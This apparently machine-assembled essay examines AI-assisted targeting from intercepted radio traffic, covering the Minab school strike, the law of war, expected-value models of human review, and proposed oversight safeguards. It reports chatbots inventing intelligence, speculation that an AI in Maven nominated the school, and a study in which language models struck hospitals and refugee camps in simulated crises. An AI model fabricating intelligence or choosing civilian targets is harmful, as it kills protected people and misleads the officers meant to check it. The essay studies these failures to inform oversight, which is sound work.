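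Catching this one mistake is also weak evidence of how often review works, because the record leaves out mistakes that nobody finds. One source told CNN that chatbots had invented information elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but did not say how often or whether anyone had acted on it.

Supporters of advance authorisation can point out that no sensible commander would let a machine board foreign ships based on a chatbot's answer. The incident therefore does not count against a munition that attacks one type of radar in an empty strip of land. It raises more doubt about a system like the one in the village, which would also act on a conclusion drawn from intercepted communications.

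The incident best supports those who say the danger begins with the intelligence. The mistake existed before anyone asked for approval, and the format made it harder to notice. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several sources told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials said the technology had increased the pressure to produce intelligence quickly. The West Point results cast some doubt on the claim about age, because the cadets were about 22 and seldom followed wrong advice. But nobody was pressing them for a report, and they had a picture to check.

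### The school in Minab

In late February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US investigators thought American forces were likely responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on how the school became a target.

American intelligence had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old.

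The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors pointed out long-standing problems with it in 2020. Some of the American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

AI's part in the strike is in dispute. Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, according to The Decoder. The journalist Karen Hao told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that people were speculating that an error by Claude had led to the bombing of the school. The Los Angeles Times' explanation does not depend on an AI error, because the outdated database entry could have misled a human planner just as easily. Both explanations could be true if Maven nominated the school because the database called it a naval facility, but nobody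 has published evidence of that. No source shows that an intercepted message caused the strike, so the Minab case is relevant to human approval rather than to signals intelligence.

Hao also relayed an argument by Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute that people believe computers so readily that an official's review of a machine's targets is not a legitimate check. The cadets usually kept their own answers when the AI was wrong, which is evidence against a sweeping version of this claim. But people who reviewed the school could have distrusted the software completely and still approved the strike if they consulted only the database, which would not have shown that children were there. The reviewers who approved the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had the same problem.

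Target vetting, an optional US military procedure that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, might have helped. US Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

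Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike each target, so human approval was probably required here and did not prevent the strike on the school. Advance authorisation would not have prevented it either if the order had covered "naval facilities in the database". The case mainly supports the view that whether approval catches errors depends on the intelligence behind it, although the fault here was neglected files rather than too much surveillance. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that more AI would help, for instance by comparing the military's entries with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

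Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI multiplies the errors people already make. This is plausible for Minab even if no program chose the school. Planners who need a thousand targets in a day reach outdated entries they might otherwise never have used, and they have less time to check each one.

### What a review is worth

How good would the officer have to be for her review to justify the strikes she approves? An invented example gives a rough idea. Suppose that 49 per cent of the software's flags are right, as in the earlier case where fighters carried 20 of the 1,000 handsets around the village. Count a correct strike as worth 10, for the harm it prevents, and a wrong one as costing 90. If the army strikes every flagged handset at once, the average result per flag is:

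0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 90 = −41

Now suppose that the officer reviews every flag. The delay loses 30 per cent of all engagements, right and wrong alike, because speakers walk away or the munition runs low on power. Of the true targets that remain, she approves 95 per cent. If *s* is the share of the errors she stops, the average becomes:

0.7 × (0.49 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.51 × (1 − *s*) × 90)

The table gives the results for 100 flags.

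| What the army does | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Average per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes at once | 49 | 51 | −41 |
| Reviews, and stops 80% of errors | 33 | 7 | −3.2 |
| Reviews, and stops 95% of errors | 33 | 2 | +1.7 |
| Never strikes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Launching the munition with an officer's review is better than not launching it only if she stops more than about 90 per cent of the errors. If she stops 80 per cent, she prevents most of the harm that immediate strikes would do, but the army would still do better not to launch. An army that compares review only with immediate strikes will miss this.

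Delay reduces the number of strikes but does not change the break-even point, because it removes correct and wrong strikes in the same proportion. Suppose the officer stops 80 per cent of errors, and could stop 95 per cent only by taking so long that 60 per cent of engagements were lost. The average would still improve from −3.2 to +0.9.

With these figures, striking at once does better than a review if more than about 96 per cent of the flags are right. For the enemy radars in the earlier comparison, about 99.9 per cent were right. Striking at once averages +9.9 there and a review +6.6, because the officer has almost no errors to stop and still loses engagements. For handsets on a front line where 92 per cent of flags were right, a review that stopped 95 per cent of errors would average +5.9, against +2.0 for striking at once. Someone could therefore consistently favour advance authorisation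 for radars and specific authorisation for handsets.

Nobody knows what share of errors real officers would stop. On a rough estimate, cadets in the West Point experiment stopped 69 per cent of the AI's errors, although they could see the aircraft. Breaking even would take about 92 per cent. The cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time, but that figure leaves out cadets whose first answer was already wrong. They had no need to switch, because there were only two possible answers and the AI had given the same one. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, about 23 per cent of them were wrong. With the 8 per cent who switched, about 31 per cent of the AI's errors would have survived.

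The officer also cannot see some errors, such as a "not" that the software dropped. To break even, she can let through only about one error in ten. If more than a tenth of the false flags come from errors she cannot see, she will not break even, however careful she is, unless someone who speaks the language listens to the recording.

### Whether anyone may set the price

The villager's family could object to the whole calculation. Its figures imply that nine correct strikes on mortar observers make up for one mistaken strike on a man who wanted a van. Someone who accepts the dignity argument would reject any such ratio. The patrol also receives most of the protection, while the villagers, who never agreed to the risk, suffer from the mistakes.

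An average is also a poor reason for a particular strike. If the officer deciding whether to strike this house doubts that the speaker is an observer, a slightly positive average over the last hundred decisions doesn't resolve her doubt.

Changing the weights assigned to outcomes can also produce almost any conclusion. If a wrong strike is given a weight of 40 instead of 90, the result for the review that stops 80 per cent of errors rises from −3.2 to +0.4, and a programme that looked harmful looks worthwhile. If the weight is 900, the officer must stop 99 per cent of errors for the programme to look worthwhile. An army that wanted to use its munitions could choose a weight that justified doing so.

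Defenders of such calculations reply that every commander who attacks without certainty accepts some risk to civilians. If she approves strikes that are right nine times in ten, she has accepted one wrong strike for every nine correct ones, even if she never writes that down. Writing it down at least lets other people object, which is a good reason to make the numbers public. But publishing the rate does not give an army the right to sacrifice villagers to save soldiers at that rate.

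The columns that count strikes are useful even to someone who refuses to assign a value to anyone's life. That person can still look at 33 correct strikes and seven wrong ones and say that seven is too many, or that even two would be. Either way, readers need to know how many wrong strikes an officer lets through, and no armed force appears to have published that figure for its own reviews.

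## What the law of war requires before acting on an intercept

The law of war applies to each attack separately and sets no acceptable number of wrong strikes. A commander therefore could not justify striking the villager's house by pointing to 33 correct strikes elsewhere. The main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mostly governs wars between states. The ICRC publishes the text as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

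By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, according to the article of that name on Kris Yotam's wiki. The United States and Iran signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so it does not bind the armies in the best-documented cases of AI targeting. Russia and Ukraine are parties. Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, still obliges all three non-parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm and take precautions. States disagree about some details, including what to do in case of doubt.

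Most of the rules apply only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as acts of violence. An army can therefore store the village recording, alert an analyst or turn a camera on the houses without meeting them. Jamming and false messages are usually not attacks either, but Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. An army whose false message sent families down a mined road could hardly claim to have taken such care.

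### Whether the speaker is a lawful target

Article 48 allows operations only against military objectives. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets because of their status, except for medics, chaplains and those who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. A corporal who radios for a laundry van is as lawful a target as one who calls for mortar fire. Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities."

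The meaning of "Send it now" therefore makes no legal difference if the speaker is a soldier, but it can determine whether he may lawfully be killed if he is a civilian. A system that strikes people for what they say is most useful when the army does not know whether they are soldiers or civilians, which is also when a misreading matters most.

The treaty does not define direct participation. In 2009, the ICRC proposed three conditions in non-binding guidance that some states partly dispute. First, the act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. Second, the harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation that the act is an essential part of. Third, the act must be specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other. This third condition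 depends on the purpose of the act itself, not on the person's state of mind. A villager who directs mortar fire at the bridge meets all three conditions, while one who asks for a van meets none.

A lookout is harder to classify. Suppose a teenager on a roof radios, "Twelve soldiers, heading for the bridge." If he is warning his neighbours to stay indoors, he keeps his protection from attack. If he is telling men who are waiting in ambush, he is taking a direct part in hostilities. If he is telling a militia that only keeps a record of patrols, the link to any later harm is probably too indirect under the ICRC's guidance. The words are the same each time, so the army has to find out who is listening and what they will do with the information.

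Whether the teenager is a lawful target also depends on timing. He speaks for a few seconds and may be at the dinner table when the munition arrives four minutes later. The ICRC's guidance counts travel to and from a hostile act as part of the act, so he might still be a lawful target while he climbs down from the roof, but not once he is at dinner. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives less protection to people who repeatedly take part in hostilities, because it rejects what lawyers call a "revolving door", in which a fighter regains protection between attacks.

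Many states consider a member of an armed group a target for as long as he belongs, so an army can avoid the timing problem by showing that the lookout is a member. The Reiss Center on Law and Security, a research centre, explains that this is difficult because armed groups have no equivalent of the national law that gives soldiers their status. States therefore look at what a person does for the group. Members often wear no uniform and live among civilians. A record of the teenager's calls shows whom he talks to, but he might talk to fighters because they are his brothers.

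In another version of the case, a fighter has left his phone at home and his mother is using it. The phone's identifier matches the one on the army's list, but she has done nothing to lose her protection. The army would have to count her death as harm to a civilian even if it said that it was attacking the phone, much as the American unit behind the Takhar strike said that it was targeting telephones. The phone is also unlikely to be a lawful target. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, "in the circumstances ruling at the time", offers a definite military advantage. Destroying a phone that she is using to ring her sister would offer hardly any military advantage.

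Suppose instead that the handset belongs to an army medic who wants an ambulance for a wounded man, and that "it" is the ambulance. The Geneva Conventions protect military medics, and Article 12 of the Protocol forbids attacks on medical units. If his side has authorised a distinctive signal to identify medical units or vehicles, the medic may use it, but he is protected without it. He may also carry a light weapon to defend his patients, though he would lose his protection if he used his radio to correct mortar fire. Before attacking a civilian medical unit, the attacker must generally give a warning under Article 13 and wait to see whether the unit heeds it. A munition that dives as soon as software flags a transmission would skip that step.

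### What follows from doubt

Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools. Neither rule specifies how much doubt is enough. Read literally, Article 50 would forbid almost every attack on someone out of uniform, because a trace of doubt nearly always remains. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops.

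The United States used to deny that any such presumption existed in customary law, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary on Articles of War, a blog run by a law institute at West Point. The Pentagon's original 2015 manual argued that a presumption could demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep soldiers away from civilians.

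The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. Under the revised manual, decision-makers must presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, Voss (2023) considered this a significant change of interpretation that left confusion about how to apply it. The manual also allows for decisions under time pressure, and personnel may still act on "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time" (quoted in The Debrief).

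In another Articles of War post, a former military lawyer objected that targeting almost always involves doubt, and that an adviser could not tell a commander how much certainty would overcome the presumption. Every military practitioner he had spoken to disliked the change.

His objection has some merit, but the village case does not depend on the exact threshold of doubt. The army has eleven seconds of speech that could be innocent, from a kind of handset that villagers also use, somewhere among three houses. Under Article 50, the British declaration or the current American manual, an officer with no other evidence would have substantial doubt about whether the speaker was a fighter. Cases are harder when she has some further evidence, such as a camera image of a man watching the bridge.

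### Whether a percentage can express the doubt

Software could give the lawyer the number he wanted. An army might decide, for instance, that doubt is too great if the estimated chance that a target is lawful is below 95 per cent.

Supporters of such a rule can argue that commanders already use thresholds without stating them. One officer may approve a strike when she is fairly sure, and another only when she is nearly certain, though both say they have no reasonable doubt. A stated figure would make them more consistent, and investigators could later check whether targets rated 95 per cent likely to be lawful were lawful 95 times in 100. It would also stop a commander from calling a flag reliable when half of such flags are wrong.

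One reason to disagree is that a high percentage may carry little information about the individual. Suppose an army knows that 95 of the 100 people with handsets in a valley are fighters, and picks one at random. The chance that he is a fighter is 95 per cent, but the army has learned nothing about him except that he has a handset. If that were enough, the army could kill all 100, including five people it had no particular reason to suspect. The American manual requires information indicating that the person is a military objective. Lawyers could argue about whether such a statistic qualifies, but it provides no way to tell the five from the 95.

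A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A score of 95 based on one sentence could fall to 20 when someone replays the recording, while the same score based on two days of observation would probably change little. An officer who could resolve the doubt with one more minute of camera footage should not be able to skip that minute because the software already gives a score of 95.

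A probability estimate is therefore more useful for ruling out a strike than for authorising one. If a well-tested system puts the chance that the target is military at 49 per cent, the officer plainly has doubt, and a rule could forbid the strike on that basis alone. At 97 per cent, she still needs to know what evidence produced the figure and what she could feasibly check.

### Verifying the target

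Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful and has no special protection. Many states understand "feasible" to mean practically possible given the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. The Pentagon added guidance on this duty in the same revision, according to its announcement in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

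Which checks are feasible depends on the people and equipment the army has available. Soldiers with one receiver and no interpreter can do little to check the village message. An army with a camera already overhead, a linguist on call and software that can replay the recording can do much more, so it has a greater legal duty to verify. Enemy fire may reduce that duty, but mainly when a check would delay action that could still protect the patrol. If the patrol is already taking cover, waiting a minute for the camera adds little danger.

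The wording of Article 57 also bears on whether a commander may authorise attacks in advance. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, reads the article as requiring that people plan and decide on attacks and can intervene in them. He quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli, who says that "only human beings are addressees" of the law of war, so a machine can neither obey nor break it. But a commander who authorises attacks in advance is also a person planning an attack, and nothing in Article 57 expressly requires her to approve each strike.

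She has to verify targets before they become targets. For enemy air-defence radars in an area without civilians, she can do much of this at dusk by checking the signal library, the map and the weapon's test results. For "any handset whose user directs fire", she can check almost nothing until somebody speaks. After that, the facts about the speaker are available only to the software, or to a person who reviews what it has found. The law therefore leaves room for advance authorisation, but an order covering the village handset would be very hard to reconcile with Article 57 while an officer could feasibly check the message.

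### Weighing the harm to civilians

Even if the officer establishes that the speaker is an enemy observer, she must call off the strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with what Article 51 calls the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This comparison comes after the test of whether the target is lawful and cannot replace it. If she thinks the speaker is probably a civilian, she may not attack him on the grounds that only one person would die.

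The village circle is 150 metres across. Assume, with invented figures, that it contains the handset 95 per cent of the time, that the location errors follow a bell curve, and that the munition kills anyone within ten metres of where it lands. If it dives on the centre, it has about a 5 per cent chance of killing the observer. If 12 residents are spread evenly over the circle, the expected number of residents killed is:

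12 × (10 ÷ 75)² = 0.21

The army would kill about four residents for every observer it hit. Walls would change the result, and a munition with a camera could do far better by steering towards the man with the handset. But someone looking at a single coordinate on a screen can't see that this strike is more likely to kill a resident than its target.

The advantage is also modest, since the strike would come too late to stop the first mortar rounds. Jamming might achieve nearly as much, and a commander who ignored that option would struggle to show that she had tried to minimise civilian harm. Article 57 also requires an attacker to choose, among military objectives that offer a similar advantage, the one whose attack endangers civilians least. If radar has traced the shells to a mortar in an orchard with nobody else nearby, the army should strike the mortar.

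The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths the safety of soldiers can justify. Armed forces set their own numerical thresholds, but these mostly determine who has to approve a strike. Drinkall cites research, based on leaked documents and testimony, which found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. The reported threshold for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008 was 35. A strike expected to kill 29 civilians could still have been unlawful if its expected military benefit was small.

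### Calling off an attack

The duty to protect civilians continues after launch. Under Article 57, an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If the receiver picks up the villager saying "The van is here, get in" three minutes into the munition's flight, one minute remains to stop the strike. Stopping it requires a person or program that compares new intercepts with attacks already under way, and a munition that can still receive an order to turn away. Under advance authorisation, the commander may be asleep when the second call arrives, so she has to arrange for someone or something else to act on it.

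An offer of surrender is the hardest kind of new information to handle. If an enemy unit broadcasts, "We are nine men at the mill. We are putting our weapons down," software built to find targets might extract nine fighters, weapons and a location. More precise directions for collecting the men would also make them easier to target.

Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. That includes anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The words "should be recognized" matter for a listening system, because an army whose receiver has recorded and translated an offer to surrender will find it hard to argue that it could not have recognised the offer.

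A radio offer to surrender still leaves uncertainty. The speaker may be setting a trap, or he may not speak for all nine men, and some may keep shooting. The Pentagon's manual requires a surrender to be genuine, clear and unconditional, and made when the other side can feasibly accept it. These are reasons for an officer to answer the call and tell the men to walk into the open with their hands up, but they do not justify a system that has no category for surrender.

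An army that deliberately fielded such a system would also risk breaking an older rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The rule binds the United States even though it never ratified the Protocol. Alaska Native News' *‘No Quarter’ Declaration by Pete Hegseth ‘Constitutes a War Crime’* notes that the Hague Convention of 1907, to which the country is a party, forbids declaring that no quarter will be given. The article reports that legal experts criticized Hegseth for promising "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies" during the war with Iran.

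### What the machine recorded and nobody read

A listening system can store a fact that would have stopped an attack if anyone had known it. Suppose that at 7:10 p.m. the receiver recorded a woman in one of the three houses saying that her grandchildren were asleep upstairs. Software transcribed the call and linked it to the house, but nobody read the transcript, and at midnight the officer approved the strike. Did the officer know about the children?

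The usual starting point is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in the autumn of 1944. He believed Soviet troops were close behind, so he had his men destroy houses across the region and drive out the inhabitants, but the pursuit never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on the charge of destroying the region. It found that the destruction had not been necessary, but that he could honestly have thought it was, given how the situation looked to him.

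The Rendulic rule protects commanders from hindsight, but it does not excuse an officer who chose not to check the information available. Britain's 1998 declaration refers to information "from all sources which is reasonably available" to commanders at the time. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia likewise judged expected civilian harm from the position of a reasonably well-informed person who made reasonable use of the available information. An investigator would therefore ask both what the officer knew and what she could reasonably have found out.

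A criminal prosecution depends more on what she actually knew. The Protocol treats an attack that causes excessive civilian losses as a grave breach only if the person who launched it knew that it would do so. A transcript in a database doesn't mean she knew, so she would probably not be guilty of that crime. This may leave nobody to punish, which is the responsibility gap again, but her state could still have violated its duty to take precautions and owe the family compensation.

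Whether the transcript was reasonably available depends on how hard it was to reach. If the call was one of millions that no program had transcribed, no officer could have found it in time. If the transcript was in English and attached to the house on her map, one click away, she should have opened it. Between those extremes, the system may have held the transcript but shown her only the evidence that supported the strike. In that case, she may have done all she could, and the people who designed or bought the system are more to blame than she is.

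How the army used its archive should decide many of these cases. If software searched the archive for reasons to suspect the people in the house, it could also have searched for signs of children there with little extra effort. The army cannot reasonably claim that the second search was impractical when it had already used the same recordings for the first.

A military lawyer might object that this makes commanders answerable for everything their machines intercept, and that armies would respond by recording less. Some critics of mass surveillance would welcome that. It would be more worrying if an army kept its files in separate systems so that nobody could say an officer had access to the inconvenient ones. The principle therefore has to cover the connections the army could reasonably have made between its files, as well as those it did make.

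The strike on the school in Minab raises the same question, although it didn't involve an intercept. An analyst's note about changes at the site never reached the commanders. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Dangers of Hegseth's “Warfighter” Ethos*, an opinion piece, adds that maps labelled the school and satellite images showed its sports field. The planners may honestly have believed that they were attacking a naval facility, but an appeal to Rendulic would be weak because they had far more time than the officer in the village and the correct information was available from several sources.

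The Pentagon had also made such information harder to use. RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* reports that the department had cut the staff who worked to prevent and investigate civilian casualties by about 90 per cent, and that its inspector general later found the cuts might have broken the law. The department was considering restoring up to half of the posts. An army that dismisses the people who check its targets has chosen to know less, whereas Rendulic had poor intelligence partly because he was in retreat.

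### Lawful tricks and unlawful ones

The enemy may also put false information into the system, and the law allows much of this. Article 37 permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to believe that the law protects him or someone else, while intending to betray that belief.

| False message | How the law treats it |
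|---|---|
| A synthetic voice tells the enemy's mortar crew to wait | Lawful ruse |
| Operators imitate the radio traffic of a battalion that does not exist | Lawful ruse |
| A decoy handset transmits fire orders from an empty barn | Lawful ruse |
| Fighters radio that they surrender, then shoot the soldiers who come to collect them | Perfidy |
| Fighters call for help for wounded men who do not exist, then ambush the rescuers | Perfidy |
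| Soldiers transmit a medical signal to get a supply convoy through unharmed | Unlawful misuse of a protected signal under Article 38, but not perfidy if nobody is killed, injured or captured |

Soldiers expect the enemy to lie about its plans, and they can protect themselves by doubting what they hear. If they could not trust a surrender or a medical signal, they would have reason to shoot people who were really surrendering or wounded. Software that learned from a few fake surrenders to ignore every surrender would create the same danger, and much faster.

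Coded speech is a less obvious case. Suppose "Send the van" is a militia's code for "fire the mortar." If an observer uses the code to hide his meaning from eavesdroppers, he is keeping a secret, as he would with encryption. If he knows that the army spares people who sound like civilians, and talks about a van so that the patrol will stay on the bridge and be killed, he comes much closer to feigning civilian status, which Article 37 lists as an example of perfidy. The recording would be the same in both cases, so a court would need other evidence of his intent.

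An army that intercepts enemy communications keeps all its legal duties even when the enemy uses a lawful ruse. If the enemy puts a decoy in a house where a family lives, it may violate its own obligation to keep civilians away from danger. But under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its duty to take precautions. The army must still do what it feasibly can to find out whether civilians are inside.

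### How language models chose targets

An officer who relies on software to suggest targets would want to know whether its suggestions tend to be lawful. Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, published a test of this in October 2025. He ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. For each language model, ten crises were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

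In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose up to three of 30 actions, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds were against military targets, five against targets with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five against civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

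| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

Only Llama and Gemini differed statistically significantly in the number of strikes on civilian targets. The models did not differ significantly in strikes on dual-use targets, which can be lawful. Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on three past attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The models tended to choose more harmful targets as the crises went on, with the average expected toll per strike rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

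Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, with six countries taking up to three actions on each of 14 turns. Strikes on civilian targets made up about 1.4 per cent of that maximum for Llama and about 0.4 per cent for Gemini. However small the share, a hospital that is not being used for military purposes is always off limits. Drinkall acknowledges that the experiment's design could have encouraged violence, since half of the available actions were strikes. He did not test human officers for comparison, and the death tolls are too rough to predict real casualties.

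OpenAI, Google and Meta have since replaced all three models, so the figures cannot show how current ones would choose. The test also differed from the problem in the village because its list labelled the hospital and the airbase, though the models sometimes chose the hospital anyway. The village system would first have to work out whether "Send it now" came from a mortar observer, a medic or a man who wanted a van.

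## What oversight would have to contain

Article 57 requires the officer to check the village message if feasible, but the system's designers and buyers have already decided much of what she can check. If they gave her a line of English text and a button, she can do little except agree or refuse. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised this problem on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported Mysyshyn's view that the person making the final decision often lacks enough information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Different safeguards provide each of these, and all have drawbacks for the army.

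### Limits on where, when and what

Limits on area, time and type of emitter mainly protect people from errors caused by a change in the system's surroundings. A boundary on the map stops anyone from accidentally taking software that works on a front line into a market town, where most of its flags would be wrong. The drawback is that an enemy observer just outside the boundary is safe from the system, and the enemy may work out where the boundary is. Decades of experience with radar-hunting weapons mainly support the limit on type of emitter.

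A limit on the number of actions helps even when nobody knows the error rate, because it guarantees a maximum number of mistakes, which a test result can't do. If the system may strike twice before a person has to renew its authority, it can make at most two mistaken strikes before then, however badly it misreads the local dialect.

These limits are uncontroversial in principle. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, government experts in the UN talks on autonomous weapons concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. In their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), they added a limit on the number of engagements and asked states to prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. The draft gave no figures for any of these limits.

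### A second look

Checking an intercept against a different kind of sensor guards against a wrong location or a misread message, provided the second source doesn't share the first one's errors. If that sensor is a camera, the commander should decide beforehand what the image must show to confirm the intercept. Otherwise an officer who sees only a roof may be satisfied that nothing contradicts the intercept, even though nothing has confirmed it.

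If trees, roofs and darkness hide 60 per cent of speakers from the drone, a strict rule would prevent 60 per cent of the strikes on real observers. Ukrainian crews already fly drones to check assessments based on intercepts, so the practice is feasible in a large war. But no army appears to have published how often these checks overturn the original assessment.

### Recorded words and machine inference

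A log entry such as "Observer requests immediate fire" mixes what the receiver recorded with what software concluded. Labels would keep them apart. For the village message, the officer's screen might show this:

| Entry | Label | How she can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, 11 seconds | Recorded | Play it |
| "They are on the bridge, do [unclear] send it now" | Machine transcript and translation; second candidate: "do not send it now" | Ask a linguist |
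| Handset among three houses | Estimate; inside the circle 95 times in 100 | Take another bearing |
| Speaker is directing mortar fire | Machine inference from the translation alone | Look for a mortar, or for a van |
| Who else is in the houses | Unknown | Camera; earlier calls |

A similar rule, Intelligence Community Directive 203, has for years required American intelligence analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. The label also has to stay with a chatbot's answer when someone copies it, or the answer can end up looking like any other intelligence report, as happened with the Chinese ship.

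Labels cost little, but they take up space and attention, and officers who see "machine inference" on every entry may stop reading it. The evidence for labels comes from errors they might have exposed, such as when the Arabic word for "payment" was mistranslated into Hebrew as the name of a weapon part. Nobody seems to have tested whether officers who see labels approve fewer wrong strikes.

### Tests on the speech and tricks to expect

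To be 95 per cent confident that the software turns fewer than one harmless message in 1,000 into an order to fire, testers need to play it about 3,000 harmless messages without a single such error, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. They need another 3,000 for each further dialect, and should start again when the maker changes the model. Even if the software passes, a brigade that intercepts 5,000 harmless messages a night could see five false orders.

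Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the Washington hearing that statistical AI can produce very different outputs after relatively small changes in its input. Testers should therefore replay the same sentence with a little more static or through another handset. They also need colleagues to play the enemy, using decoys, replayed recordings and cloned voices.

The Arabic comparisons are strong evidence for testing on local speech. The evidence for deception tests comes mostly from the history of radio deception, and the test results go out of date once the enemy thinks of a new deception. An army that waits for all this testing may also leave its patrols without a warning system for months.

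### When the link fails or the facts change

A munition that needs an officer's approval should not attack if it loses contact with her. An enemy can therefore save the observer and waste the munition by jamming the link. Before launch, the crew should choose an empty field where the munition can come down if this happens.

The rules on mines offer a precedent for a numerical limit on failures. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the UN also holds talks on autonomous weapons, requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. It also requires a backup so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. States could set a similar limit for munitions that lose contact. The GGE on LAWS draft mentioned timely deactivation and self-destruction but set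 no rate.

The power to abort protects people when something changes after approval, but only if the news arrives early enough. Suppose that software needs 20 seconds to transcribe and translate a new call, the officer needs 30 seconds to read it and decide, and the munition needs 15 seconds to receive the order and turn away. A call can then save the house only if it comes in the first 175 seconds of the munition's 240-second flight. If the villager says "The van is here, get in" three minutes after launch, the call comes five seconds too late. If the officer first has to spend 30 seconds on each of two alerts about other munitions, the call must come within 115 seconds of launch. Mysyshyn doubted at the hearing that someone supervising several AI systems could notice a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm.

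An abort channel also gives the enemy something to attack, because a forged order could turn every munition away. Encryption makes forgery much harder but adds equipment that can fail.

### Records and results

Records can stop an army from repeating the mistake that killed the first family. Investigators used recordings from the USS Vincennes, for example, to learn what its crew had misread. For the village, they would need the audio, the exact version of each program, the commander's order, what the officer's screen showed, and a log of what she opened and for how long. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned at the hearing that faster targeting can make it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. A log showing that an officer approved the strike after four seconds without playing the recording would nearly settle that question.

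Chapa urged policymakers to ask whether a system's decisions can be audited afterwards, because it is harder to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, also point out that technical logs can show that an agent had permission to act without showing who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each AI system to an identified person or organisation, with limited authority that can be withdrawn. Their proposal mostly concerns companies and public bodies, and they list empirical validation among its open questions.

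Detailed records can reveal to an enemy what the army can intercept, so somebody has to guard them. Keeping them also conflicts with limits on surveillance. An army could reduce that conflict by keeping the recordings related to an attack and deleting everything else after, say, 30 days. The villager's afternoon call to his cousin would still be available that night, but two years of his conversations would not.

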